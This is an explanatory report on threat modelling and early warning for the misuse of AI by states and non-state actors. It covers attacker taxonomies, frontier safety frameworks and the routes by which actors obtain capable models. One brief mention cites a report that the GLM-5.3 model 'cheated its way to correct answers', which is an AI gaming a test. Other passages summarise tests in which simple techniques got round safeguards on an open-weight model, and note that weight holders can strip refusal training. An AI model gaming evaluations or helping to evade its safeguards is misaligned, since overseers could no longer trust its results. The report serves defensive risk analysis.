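# Threat modelling and early warning for the misuse of AI by states and non-state actors

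## What are a threat model and an early-warning indicator?

Threat modelling means working out in advance who might want to do harm, how they would do it and what damage would follow. Soldiers, software engineers and intelligence services all do some version of it. AI developers and governments now do it for AI, because a general-purpose model that writes code or explains chemistry for ordinary customers can do the same for criminals, terrorists and hostile states. Threat modelling is paired with early warning, which means watching for signs that a threat is becoming more likely and telling someone who can still do something about it.

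This report applies threat modelling and early warning to misuse, in which a person or organisation deliberately uses a model to cause harm. Misalignment, in which a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend, is a separate problem, though a single incident can involve both.

### Actor, route and outcome

A threat model has three parts. The threat actor is the person, group or state that might use AI to cause harm. The misuse route is the sequence of steps between the actor's access to a model and the harm. The outcome is the harm itself, described specifically enough that an observer could tell whether it had happened. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, defines a threat model with the same elements. A threat model that lacks one of these parts is hard to use. For example,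 "Hackers could use AI against hospitals" has no route, so nobody can tell which step to test or block.

Suppose a criminal group wants to extort a company by locking its files and selling back the key. Very roughly, the group has to get in and lock the data, the company has to pay, and the money has to arrive in a form the group can spend. If a new AI model is very good at breaking into networks, how much danger it adds depends on who uses it. The table below compares a crew of skilled intruders with a fraud ring whose members know how to move money but can barely get into a network. The figures are invented, and the last column is the product of the other three because every step has to succeed.

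| | Gets in and locks the data | Company pays | Money arrives | Whole route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in crew, no model | 80% | 25% | 80% | 16% |
| Break-in crew, with model | 95% | 25% | 80% | 19% |
| Fraud ring, no model | 5% | 25% | 80% | 1% |
| Fraud ring, with model | 50% | 25% | 80% | 10% |

The same model, with the same score in a test of hacking skill, barely helps the crew but multiplies the ring's chance of success by ten. If the company keeps good backups, so that the chance of its paying falls from 25% to 5%, the chance of success with the model falls below 4% for the crew and to 2% for the ring. The model's ability is one input to the risk, and we can tell very little about the risk from the test score without knowing the other inputs.

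This arithmetic is crude, because real groups try again, change their methods and attack many companies at once. If the AI model let the crew attack ten companies in the time it used to need for one, the crew could expect nearly twelve times as many payouts (ten attempts at 19% against one at 16%), and would look like the bigger worry after all. A threat model therefore needs to account for the number of attacks as well as the odds that each one succeeds.

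### Where the practice comes from

AI developers break an attack into steps, a practice they took from cybersecurity, which had taken it from the military. United States targeting doctrine has a "kill chain" of six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In 2011 Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, of the defence company Lockheed Martin, adapted the idea to computer intrusions in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. Their version, now known as the Cyber Kill Chain, has seven stages: reconnaissance (studying the target), weaponization (preparing malicious software), delivery (getting it to the target), exploitation (making it run), installation (securing a lasting foothold), command and control (steering it from outside), and actions on objectives (doing what the intruders came to do).

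Dividing an attack into stages was meant to help defenders. Intruders must complete every stage, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. Intruders also reuse their tools, so a defender who reconstructs one attempt is better prepared for the next. Hutchins and colleagues even concluded that such attackers have no inherent advantage. That conclusion depends on defenders adapting faster than attackers, which might not hold if attackers use a rapidly improving AI model.

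MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, built a more detailed tool. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) describe it in *MITRE ATT&CK* as a catalogue of what real intruders have done, sorted into tactics (an intruder's short-term goals) and techniques (the means of reaching them). MITRE built the first version in 2013 for exercises on its own network, where one team imitated known intruders and another tried to spot them. It published the catalogue in 2015, with 96 techniques under nine tactics. Strom and colleagues warn against treating it as a checklist. Intruders run some of the same everyday commands as the people who maintain a network, and an alarm on every use would produce more alerts than an analyst could check. Anyone watching for misuse of AI has the same difficulty, since a person who asks a model about a software flaw may well want to fix it.

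Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, points out that the Kill Chain and ATT&CK both describe behaviour that somebody has already observed. This limitation matters more for AI than it did for network defence. The frameworks are less suited to a decision about an unreleased model than to the investigation of an incident, because the people who might misuse the model have not yet acted, and some have never been able to. An analyst has to reason from those people's goals and resources instead.

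Intelligence services have long assessed threats with a simple formula. Vandepeer (2011), in *Rethinking Threat*, traces its published form to J. David Singer, who wrote in 1958 that perceived threat equals estimated capability times estimated intent, though agencies were already thinking in those terms. Because the factors are multiplied, the threat is zero if either one is zero. An ally with skilled hackers poses no threat because it has no intent to attack, and an angry amateur without skills poses none until an AI model supplies them. Practitioners often add a third factor, opportunity, which is the chance to reach the target. A columnist at the trade outlet SecurityWeek calls capability, opportunity and intent the "Threat Triangle" and likens it to military rules of engagement. UK government guidance is to rate each actor from very low to very high, with notes on motivation, intent and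 capability.

The actor is central to threat modelling. The Bank of England's *Understanding Cyber Threat Intelligence Operations* (2016), a guide for testing banks' defences, describes a weak password as a vulnerability and whoever exploits it as the threat. By the same reasoning, the threat is the actor who misuses an AI model rather than the model itself, which changes what the actor can do.

Vandepeer thinks the old formula is too simple for non-state actors. Governments developed it to assess clearly defined states, whose forces analysts could at least try to count. After reviewing the intelligence record on the September 2001 attacks in the United States, the 2002 Bali bombings and the 2005 London bombings, Vandepeer argues that it works poorly for loose, shifting groups whose capability and intent are both hard to assess. AI probably makes this worse, because a group that downloads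 a model gains capability without buying equipment, recruiting specialists or doing much else that an outsider would notice.

### Ladders, gates and bottlenecks

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) gives a convenient picture of how AI changes an actor's position. It is a short blog post by an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and is more useful for this picture than as an authority on the evidence.

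A particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor when that actor has enough money, expertise, equipment, materials, personnel and access. Almost every actor starts with some of these. A state laboratory has most of them and a lone novice has very few. AI can provide some of what is missing, but not all of it. A model may explain how uranium enrichment works, but it cannot supply the centrifuges, and it can write propaganda but cannot supply an audience that trusts the source. How difficult an outcome is to achieve is separate from how severe it would be. On this view, an impressive AI capability becomes dangerous only when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm.

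Uplift, a term used throughout the field, is how much using a model improves an actor's chance, speed or scale of success. In the extortion example, uplift was nine percentage points for the fraud ring and three for the break-in crew.

The bottleneck is the step that most limits a given actor. Without the model, the ring's bottleneck was breaking in, which had a 5% chance of success. Once the model raises that chance to 50%, the company's reluctance to pay becomes the bottleneck, and even flawless hacking would at most double the ring's overall chance of success. A threat model goes out of date when the bottleneck changes. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to find the steps that hold attackers back most, concentrate safeguards there, and keep revising the analysis as attackers' habits change.

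Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what actors could already do with existing tools. Suppose the ring could have hired a freelance intruder, or used an older model, and got in 40% of the time. Its odds over the whole route were then already 8%, and the new model adds two percentage points instead of nine. Marginal risk therefore depends on the baseline, and Zhang notes that a shared one is often difficult to establish. If each developer compares its new model with the best one already available, ten releases in a row can each add a little risk while the total rises a lot. Each assessment would be accurate, but developers would also need to compare their models against a fixed baseline to see the total increase.

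One weakness of the ladder is that it treats each gate as either within reach or not. This works for a rare catastrophe, such as a terrorist group's first usable biological weapon, but less well for extortion, which many groups can already carry out. There, AI mostly changes how many groups do it, how fast and against how many victims. CSIS includes speed, scale, reliability and concealment among the things to measure, but they have no obvious place on the ladder.

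These distinctions came to matter in practice for most AI companies because of frontier safety frameworks, which became standard after a summit of governments and developers in Seoul in May 2024. A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for handling severe risks from its most capable models, and its core is a set of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold, the company adds safeguards that it named beforehand or holds the model back. Zhang counted twelve developers with such policies in April 2026, nearly all of them with thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. California's SB 53 also requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage risk, and the European Union's AI Act imposes documentation duties. Companies need threat models to make their thresholds meaningful.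 A promise to act when a model gives attackers "significant" help means little until someone has specified which attackers, which step of an attack and what harm. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers still have to use their own judgement about what "significant" means.

### Indications and warning

A threat model is a set of conjectures about what somebody might do. Intelligence analysts have long checked such conjectures against incoming evidence, a practice they call indications and warning. The classic account is Cynthia Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), a condensed version of a classified textbook from the early 1970s. Grabo specialised in this work for the United States government from 1949 to 1980. *Anticipating Surprise* distinguishes between "indicator" and "indication", which most people use interchangeably. An indicator is a step that an adversary would be likely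 to take in preparing to attack, so analysts put it on a list in advance. An indication is information that the step is happening. For example, calling up reservists is an indicator, and a report that the call-up letters have gone out is an indication.

Analysts have to write the list first because almost anything looks meaningful, or innocent, once they have a theory. An early-warning indicator for AI misuse is likewise an observable sign, specified in advance, that a threat is becoming more likely. An indicator becomes a trigger when someone attaches a particular response to a particular value of it. Network defenders use "indicator" in nearly the opposite sense. Hutchins and colleagues define it as any piece of information that objectively describes an intrusion, such as the address an attack came from, so it is a trace of something an intruder has already done or tried to do.

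Indicators can also be leading or lagging, meaning that they change before or after the harm. In the extortion case, a jump in models' scores on break-in tasks would be a leading indicator, and a rise in insurance claims for ransoms would be a lagging one. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2019), a body of insurance risk specialists, suggest ranking indicators by how early they appear. One to three months' notice allows only a quick tactical response, while more than six months allows a planned, strategic one. The slides also rank indicators by diagnosticity, meaning how well a sign points to one future over the others. Earlier indicators tend to be less diagnostic. Ransom claims are solid evidence of extortion, but they appear only after the harm is done. Test scores come early but are compatible with many futures, including one in which defenders get most of the benefit. The slides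 suggest combining several indicators when each is only middling.

A warning also differs from a forecast, which assigns a likelihood to an event and which anyone can check later. *(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor, 2023) found no agreed definition of warning in American intelligence, but it found recurring themes: a warning is a communication, it has to be timely, and it has to persuade someone who can decide. John Bird, a former national intelligence officer for warning, said that "warning that comes too late is not warning, it is entertainment." Warning too early is also a problem, because an official who has heard several alarms and seen no attack stops listening.

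Grabo gives an example from October 1969, when American analysts saw North Vietnamese troops moving towards the Plaine des Jarres in Laos and forecast a major offensive. They repeated the forecast for eight weeks, then dropped it because readers had begun to question an attack that had not come. They revived it in January, and the offensive began in mid-February. Grabo concludes that strategic warning is about whether an attack is probable, and that its date is the least reliable part of any judgement.

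A warning can also fail when its judgement is correct, if nobody acts on it. By mid-November 1950, about ten days before the main Chinese offensive in Korea, an American interagency committee had judged a major Chinese intervention likely. Grabo counts this as a failure of warning because nobody ordered the advancing troops to halt or prepare defences. If the troops had done so and China had then held back, the committee's judgement might have looked like a false alarm. Warnings are therefore hard to score, because a good one can prevent the event it predicted.

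An adversary's decisions are the hardest thing to warn about. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) studied AI as a tool for predicting geopolitical events. It found that individuals' intentions are difficult to model even with high-quality secret intelligence, and it rated tracking risk indicators among the more promising uses. Intent still affects what a defender should do, and MITRE's *Using Intent Based Indications and Warning to Prevent Terrorist Cyber Attacks* (2023) argues for indicators that focus more on it. Grabo rejected the old rule that intelligence should judge only capabilities. Analysts often got the capabilities wrong, usually by underestimating the forces in a build-up, and a large build-up was itself good evidence of intent. That last inference works poorly for AI, because massing an army is expensive and hard to explain away, whereas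 millions of people with no hostile purpose have access to a capable model.

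## Who might misuse AI, and how are their means described?

Because intentions are hard to observe, most threat models start from means: the skill, people, money, equipment and time that an actor could put into an attack. Everyday labels are a poor guide to these. STIX, a standard vocabulary that network defenders use to share reports on attackers, has twelve types of threat actor, including criminal, hacker and terrorist. The terrorist label covers both the person who stabbed the British MP Stephen Timms in 2010, who spent at most about $75 by Zhang's estimate, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which spent the equivalent of $69 million on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin. An AI model would have been no use for the stabbing but might have helped Aum Shinrikyo a lot.

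### RAND's scale of cyber operations

RAND, an American research organisation, sorts attacks by the resources behind them into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. It drew up the scale for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on how developers could stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. The table summarises the definitions, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints in full.

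| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations |
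| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of publicly known methods | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

The levels also differ in what the attackers start with. An OC1 operation starts with nothing, an OC3 operation has major attack infrastructure, and operations at OC4 and OC5 can draw on a state's legal cover and its power to intercept communications. OC3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who have far less money and expertise than a criminal syndicate but already have access. RAND groups insiders with syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment.

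The scale ranks operations rather than the actors who run them. Experienced hackers who send out an untargeted attack and hope that somebody falls for it are running an OC1 operation. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Calling a country "an OC5 actor" therefore leaves out how badly it wants a particular target, which a defender needs to know.

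RAND acknowledges that it combined funding, expertise, workforce, access and infrastructure into a single ranking, in which each level includes everything below it. This is a reasonable simplification for theft from a computer network, but it works less well for other kinds of misuse, because ten professional hackers with a million dollars might know no biology. For example, Google DeepMind argues in its safety policy that the people who would gain most from a model's help with chemical or biological weapons have low to medium resources, and so are unlikely to match an OC3 group's ability to steal the model.

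The descriptions of the upper levels are also less certain than those of the lower ones. RAND asked experts how feasible each of 38 methods of attack would be at each level, and they agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Budgets are a poor guide at the upper levels, since a state can cheaply reuse tools it has already built.

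### Six attributes instead of one scale

Zhang's taxonomy separates the factors that RAND combined. It has six attributes, each with four or five tiers. An analyst describes an actor by choosing one tier, or a range of tiers, for each attribute.

| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Basic: writes prompts; Intermediate: runs its own model; Advanced: builds tools around models; Expert: alters a model's weights; Pioneer: extends what anyone can do |
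| Prior domain knowledge (of biology, hacking and so on) | Uninformed; Aware: can follow a protocol; Educated: can plan an approach; Skilled: can carry it out and fix problems alone; Authoritative: can innovate |
| Organisational capacity | Siloed: one to four people; Group: about 4 to 12; Specialized: 12 to 30, with defined roles; Structured: 30 to 100, with central command; Institutional: 100 or more |
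| Operational infrastructure | General: open to anyone; Privileged: restricted, through an employer or other intermediary; Dedicated: the actor's own; Extensive: large permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000; to $50,000; to $1 million; to $10 million; above |
| Time horizon | Under a day; to a week; to a month; to six months; longer |

The first four sets of tiers come mainly from existing theories. Zhang adapted the technical sophistication tiers from STIX's seven-level scale of hackers' skill. The knowledge tiers draw on Dreyfus's account of how adults progress from novice to expert, and on research into tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by doing and cannot get from a manual. In a history of weapons programmes, Ouagrham-Gormley identified a shortage of this know-how as one of their main obstacles. The organisational tiers are based on Kilberg's study of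 254 cases of terrorist organisation between 1970 and 2007. The infrastructure tiers are based on network defenders' distinction between equipment that attackers own and equipment they borrow.

Zhang used data for money and time. Oftedal studied forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 and found that nearly all cost less than $50,000. The September 2001 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, which puts them in the middle tier. For planning time, Zhang used a database of American terrorism cases, 272 of which had usable dates. About one in five of those took ten days or less to plan, and 98% took less than three years. For cyberattacks, Zhang used figures from the security company Mandiant, which found that intruders in 2025 spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone noticed. Zhang concedes that the two sources measure different things, since the terrorism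 figures cover preparation and Mandiant's cover only the time after the intruder gets in.

The financial tiers have a similar problem. Zhang defines financial capacity as the money an actor has available, but the data show what past attacks cost, and a rich group can mount a cheap attack. The taxonomy is also much finer at the bottom than at the top. Its highest tiers start at 100 people, $10 million and six months, so an OC4 operation and an OC5 operation with a hundred times the budget would be rated almost the same. Zhang's attributes are therefore better suited to analysing lone attackers and small groups, while RAND's scale is better for telling one state operation from another.

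Assigning the tiers takes judgement as well. One of Zhang's worked examples is a radicalised microbiology graduate with access to a university laboratory, several months and very little money. Zhang says this person has minimal experience of AI beyond consumer chat interfaces, which sounds like the Basic tier, but rates them as Intermediate, the tier for people who run their own models. If the taxonomy's author can be off by a tier, two companies' ratings would probably differ by at least as much. The tiers also allow 12,500 combinations, so somebody still has to decide which few are worth worrying about.

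### What a small cell lacks and what a state lacks

The table below applies Zhang's tiers to two invented actors, a cell of three extremists and the intelligence service of a capable state.

| Attribute | Extremist cell | State service |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Basic | Expert |
| Prior domain knowledge | Aware | Skilled to Authoritative |
| Organisational capacity | Siloed | Institutional |
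| Operational infrastructure | General | Extensive |
| Financial capacity | $1,000 to $50,000 | Above $10 million |
| Time horizon | One to six months | More than six months |

The cell has time and about as much money as most of the European plots needed, but it lacks knowledge, people and restricted equipment. An AI model can supply much of the knowledge and, if it can work through long tasks unaided, some of the labour, but it cannot supply a laboratory. The lack of a laboratory matters a great deal for a biological weapon and hardly at all for a cyberattack, because an attacker can do much with an ordinary computer and an internet connection. I therefore expect AI to make up for more of what the cell lacks in hacking than in biology. Zhang mentions that a homegrown cell might instead score high on knowledge and low on money and infrastructure, in which case a model that explains things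 would add little.

The state service is at or near the top of every row in this taxonomy, but it lacks enough skilled people for all the targets it would like to reach. State cyber forces are already large. RAND cites a remark by the FBI's director that implied China had more than 175,000 hackers, and allegations that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. Yet even the most capable states run only a few OC5 operations. If a model let an OC4 team do some of the work of an OC5 team, such a state could run more first-rate operations without recruiting anyone.

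Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024), a one-page chart from an AI security company, has one column for the expertise attackers gain from AI and another for the scale. It only roughly fits the usual summary that states gain scale and everyone else gains skill. A technical person who is not a security expert gains the ability to run an attack from start to finish, and a state gains "massive scaling" of its long-running intrusion campaigns. But criminal groups also gain scale, through deceptive messages tailored to each victim, and states also gain expertise, in the form of new kinds of attack. The chart consists of expert conjectures with no data behind them, though it includes a possibility that Zhang's profiles can miss, in which someone uses AI to build an automated attack tool and passes it on to a person who needs no skill with AI to use it.

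States have two further reasons to want AI: speed and concealment. A software flaw is most valuable before the software's owner repairs it, and a spying operation loses most of its value once it is discovered. RAND reports that most advanced intrusion campaigns last for years before anyone finds them, and AI could help keep such long operations consistent and careful. But an intelligence service that sends requests to a foreign company's model gives that company a record of them, so a state that cares about secrecy has a strong reason to run its own copy of a model, whether built, downloaded or stolen.

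### How AI companies describe attackers

Few companies describe attackers in nearly this much detail. Zhang went through the twelve frontier safety frameworks in force in April 2026 and copied out every description of someone who might use a model for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Four frameworks (Cohere's, NAVER's, Nvidia's and xAI's) contained none. Google DeepMind and Meta mostly used undefined labels such as "well-resourced" and "moderate skill".

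The other six gave at least one detail that an outsider could check, usually the attacker's education. Amazon described someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, and the Emirati company G42 described someone with introductory biology. Microsoft distinguished a person with a scientific or technical education from an expert with a doctorate. OpenAI explained "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic gave the example of an undergraduate science degree for weapons, but described no attacker for cyber. Magic, a start-up, gave the fullest description: a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million of computing power. That covers three or four of Zhang's six attributes. Most of the other descriptions cover one or two, and they hardly mention equipment.

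All twelve had at least published a policy. Zhang points out that most major developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have published no descriptions of attackers, and names DeepSeek and MiniMax as examples. These developers arguably need a threat model most, because they cannot withdraw a model after release or see who is using it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published new wording since Zhang's survey. In 2025 Anthropic had a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" to develop weapons. By April 2026 the wording was "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, refers to a "well-resourced team" and gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities.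 A model meets the threshold if it lets such a team do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The new wording is an improvement because a tester could now assemble something like that team. The policy's list of changes since April does not mention cyber attackers.

OpenAI's main policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, dates from April 2025. Its High threshold for cyberattacks, reproduced in the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, describes what the model can do without naming an attacker. In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new laws in California and the European Union. The matching tier in that document refers to substantial help to "small organizations", which is more specific but could mean a gang of five or a company of fifty. The older framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's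 approach, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that a new version was in preparation.

The two companies also use different baselines. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compares its well-resourced team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. Because both baselines are fixed, a slow rise in risk stays visible, but a result measured against one baseline does not apply to the other.

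### Can a threat model leave out motive?

Neither RAND's levels nor Zhang's attributes include motive. Zhang lists capacities that would help someone do harm with AI, and motive is not a capacity. But motive still affects how threats are assessed. In Zhang's second worked example, a criminal group of five has a time horizon of less than a week because its members want quick returns, whereas the radicalised graduate has kept going for months out of ideological commitment. RAND told its experts to consider whether an attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the costs and risks, when they judged whether an attack was feasible. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry call for security that can withstand the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, but would not require developers inside such a regime to treat one another as threats, so two organisations with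 identical means could be treated differently.

The evidence on motive is thin and comes mostly from people who acted or were caught. Court records and seized messages show what those people wanted within the limits of what they could do. A group that had no prospect of making a nerve agent never had to decide whether to use one. Aum Shinrikyo shows that a group with enough money can want to use one, but we cannot estimate from one case how many others would have done the same. This makes misuse of AI hard to forecast, because the people of most interest are those who could not act before.

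How much motive matters depends on what the threat model is for. In an invented example, a new AI model raises the number of people able to carry out some attack from 1,000 to 100,000. If one person in 10,000 would want to, the expected number who are both willing and able rises from 0.1 to 10. If only one in a million would, it rises from 0.001 to 0.1. The danger grows a hundredfold in both cases, and an analyst can calculate that without knowing anything about motive. But the analyst needs to know how common the motive is to tell whether to expect 10 attackers, which would be an emergency, or 0.1, which might be tolerable, depending on the harm.

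A developer can ignore motive when testing how much a model adds to an actor's abilities, but has to consider it when estimating how many attacks to expect. Even the hundredfold figure assumes that people who are newly able to attack are as likely to want to as those who already were. They might not be, because experts have spent years training among colleagues who might have noticed something wrong, and novices have not been screened in this way.

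The case for ignoring motive is stronger when a developer is deciding whether to release an open-weight model. Intentions can change within months, and the model will still be in circulation years later, so the developer cannot rely on people who are harmless today to remain so.

### When the model supplies the skill

A more basic objection is that AI makes all these tiers unreliable. According to Anadolu Agency's summary, a 2026 report from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk warned that AI could make sophisticated cyberattacks cheaper, faster and available to a much wider range of people. If so, a sophisticated attack would no longer show that the attacker is highly skilled, and it would be dangerously wrong to assume that someone in the lowest tier for knowledge can manage only crude attacks.

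A successful attack was never very reliable evidence of a skilled attacker. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged several methods feasible even for an amateur (OC1) operation, including deceiving employees and using exposed passwords, because these methods depend on the defender's mistakes. With AI, amateurs may become able to use difficult methods too.

A profile should describe the actor before AI is added. Zhang defines prior domain knowledge as expertise that the actor has independently of AI. On this view, a novice with a powerful model is still a novice, and whatever the model adds counts as uplift. If the profile included the model's help, the developer would be counting that help twice. RAND's scale can still be used in a similar way, although its examples of who runs such operations go out of date. Its definitions refer to operations "comparable to" the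 work of a given number of professionals, so a single person whose AI agents do the work of ten experienced hackers is running an OC3 operation.

I think the reply is right about tests carried out before a model's release, but it is hard to apply. Zhang's first attribute, technical sophistication, means skill with AI, and a model that can set up and run other models would give a beginner much of that skill. Money can also stand in for skill. Zhang cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that models succeed at more hacking tasks when they can use more computing power, so an unskilled actor with a large budget may do better than a skilled one without. Zhang treats the six attributes as independent, but AI is making them less so. The actor without AI is also becoming hypothetical, because soon almost nobody will have learned biology or programming without it. Setting the baseline at a year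 such as 2021 or 2023 deals with this by convention, but the choice will seem more artificial each year.

The objection still holds for an investigator, who sees the attack first and has to work back to the attacker. A skilful intrusion used to be fair evidence that a state or a large criminal group was responsible, but that evidence weakens as more people get access to a model that can do the skilful part.

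## How do actors obtain capable models, and how soon?

If a model can supply the skill for an attack, a threat model has to include the date each actor gets access to that model. The six main ways of getting access differ in who can use them and how much control they leave the developer.

| Source of access | Who can use it | What the developer can see | What the developer can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
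| Hosted model with safeguards | Almost anyone | Every request, but not always who sent it | Requests, accounts or the whole service |
| Restricted release | Vetted organisations, and anyone who breaks into their accounts | Every request, from a short list of users | The same, plus who joins |
| Open-weight model | Anyone who owns or rents suitable hardware | Nothing on private machines | Nothing after release |
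| Stolen weights | Capable states, some criminal groups, insiders | The theft, with luck | The theft, if somebody notices in time |
| Distilled copy | Companies and states that can train models | The requests that the copier sends | Those requests, but not the finished copy |
| A state's own model | That state and its chosen partners | Everything, but the developer answers to the state | Whatever the state allows it to stop |

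### Access that the developer controls

A hosted model runs on the developer's machines and answers requests over the internet. Even an amateur can use the strongest public models this way on the day they come out, so the safeguards matter a great deal. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports a test of simple techniques for getting round them. The techniques worked 64% to 100% of the time against GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and never against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's. A novice would also try simple techniques, so the result is weaker evidence about what a patient expert could do.

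A developer may not know who is sending requests, even if it sees every one. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains*, 2026). A small cell that needed only a few hundred answers would be much harder to notice.

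In a restricted release, the developer admits only users it has vetted. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview this way in April 2026 because of its ability to attack software, and CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* describes the same arrangement for the later Mythos 5. OpenAI also requires organisations to register before using its most capable models for cybersecurity work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A threat actor would have to pass the vetting, recruit someone inside an approved organisation or break into one. A state could do any of these, but a lone extremist probably could not. Governments can also restrict access. Washington decided in June 2026 to block foreign users from Claude Fable 5, according to South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*.

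That same month, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued prematurely that restricting closed models no longer made much difference. The best open-weight model for cyber at the time was probably GLM-5.2, and CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview, meanwhile, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But Uren was right that the restriction would not work for long, because Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August.

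### Access that the developer cannot withdraw

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently gives up control of the model. Even if the developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests, users who have the weights can often undo that training easily.

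Z.ai took precautions with GLM-5.3. It held the weights back for about two weeks of security checks, added systems to screen risky requests and planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. But anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave out the screening. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused nothing when Irregular tested it, though it completed only 3 of 13 attack scenarios.

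Running a large model privately is expensive. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight top-end AI chips. States and some criminal groups can afford that. The extremist cell from the previous section would have to rent access from a hosting company, which could keep records and ban it, though the cell could then move to another host. An August 2025 study by Epoch AI, listed in its *Open-weight models*, found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year. The cell could therefore run a model with a given capability privately, but later than a state could.

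Theft gives the thief the original model with no delay. Who can steal the weights depends on how well the developer guards them. An insider or an OC3 group may be able to steal from a careless company, while a careful one might be safe from everyone below OC4 or OC5. The size of the files helps the defender a little. Copying 1.56 terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about three and a half hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to a thousandth of that speed, the copy takes nearly five months, which gives somebody a chance to notice.

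Once a model's weights are stolen, the developer has no more control over their use than if it had published them, although the thief has good reason not to share them. Outsiders cannot tell how often such thefts happen. Since most top-level state attacks seem to stay secret, a lack of reported thefts is only weak evidence that thefts are rare.

A state with its own capable AI companies, such as the United States or China, might use a model that a domestic company has not released, or train one in secret, so it does not need to steal one or rely on a foreign supplier. Outsiders would learn only what the company or the state chose to publish.

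### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The copier collects these outputs by sending the stronger model a very large number of requests, usually through ordinary hosted access. The resulting imitation may be weak at anything the copier did not ask about. Large-scale distillation takes a training team and a lot of computing power, so small groups mostly benefit later, when somebody publishes the finished model.

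Anthropic has published the most specific figures. It reported 16 million exchanges in February. It later accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of 28.8 million more between 22 April and 5 June 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). That is about 640,000 a day. In September Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. Only Anthropic can see the logs behind these numbers, and it has a commercial interest in the dispute. The numbers do not show how much any model improved as a result.

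The American government makes a broader accusation. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. The advisory covers activity since late 2024 and, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. CyberScoop quotes the advisory as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. CyberInsider reports that the agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity.

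China has given two different replies. When the White House made a similar accusation in an April memo, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a November Reuters report. Developers do routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but that defence does not address the charge that the companies used fraudulent accounts and broke the terms of service.

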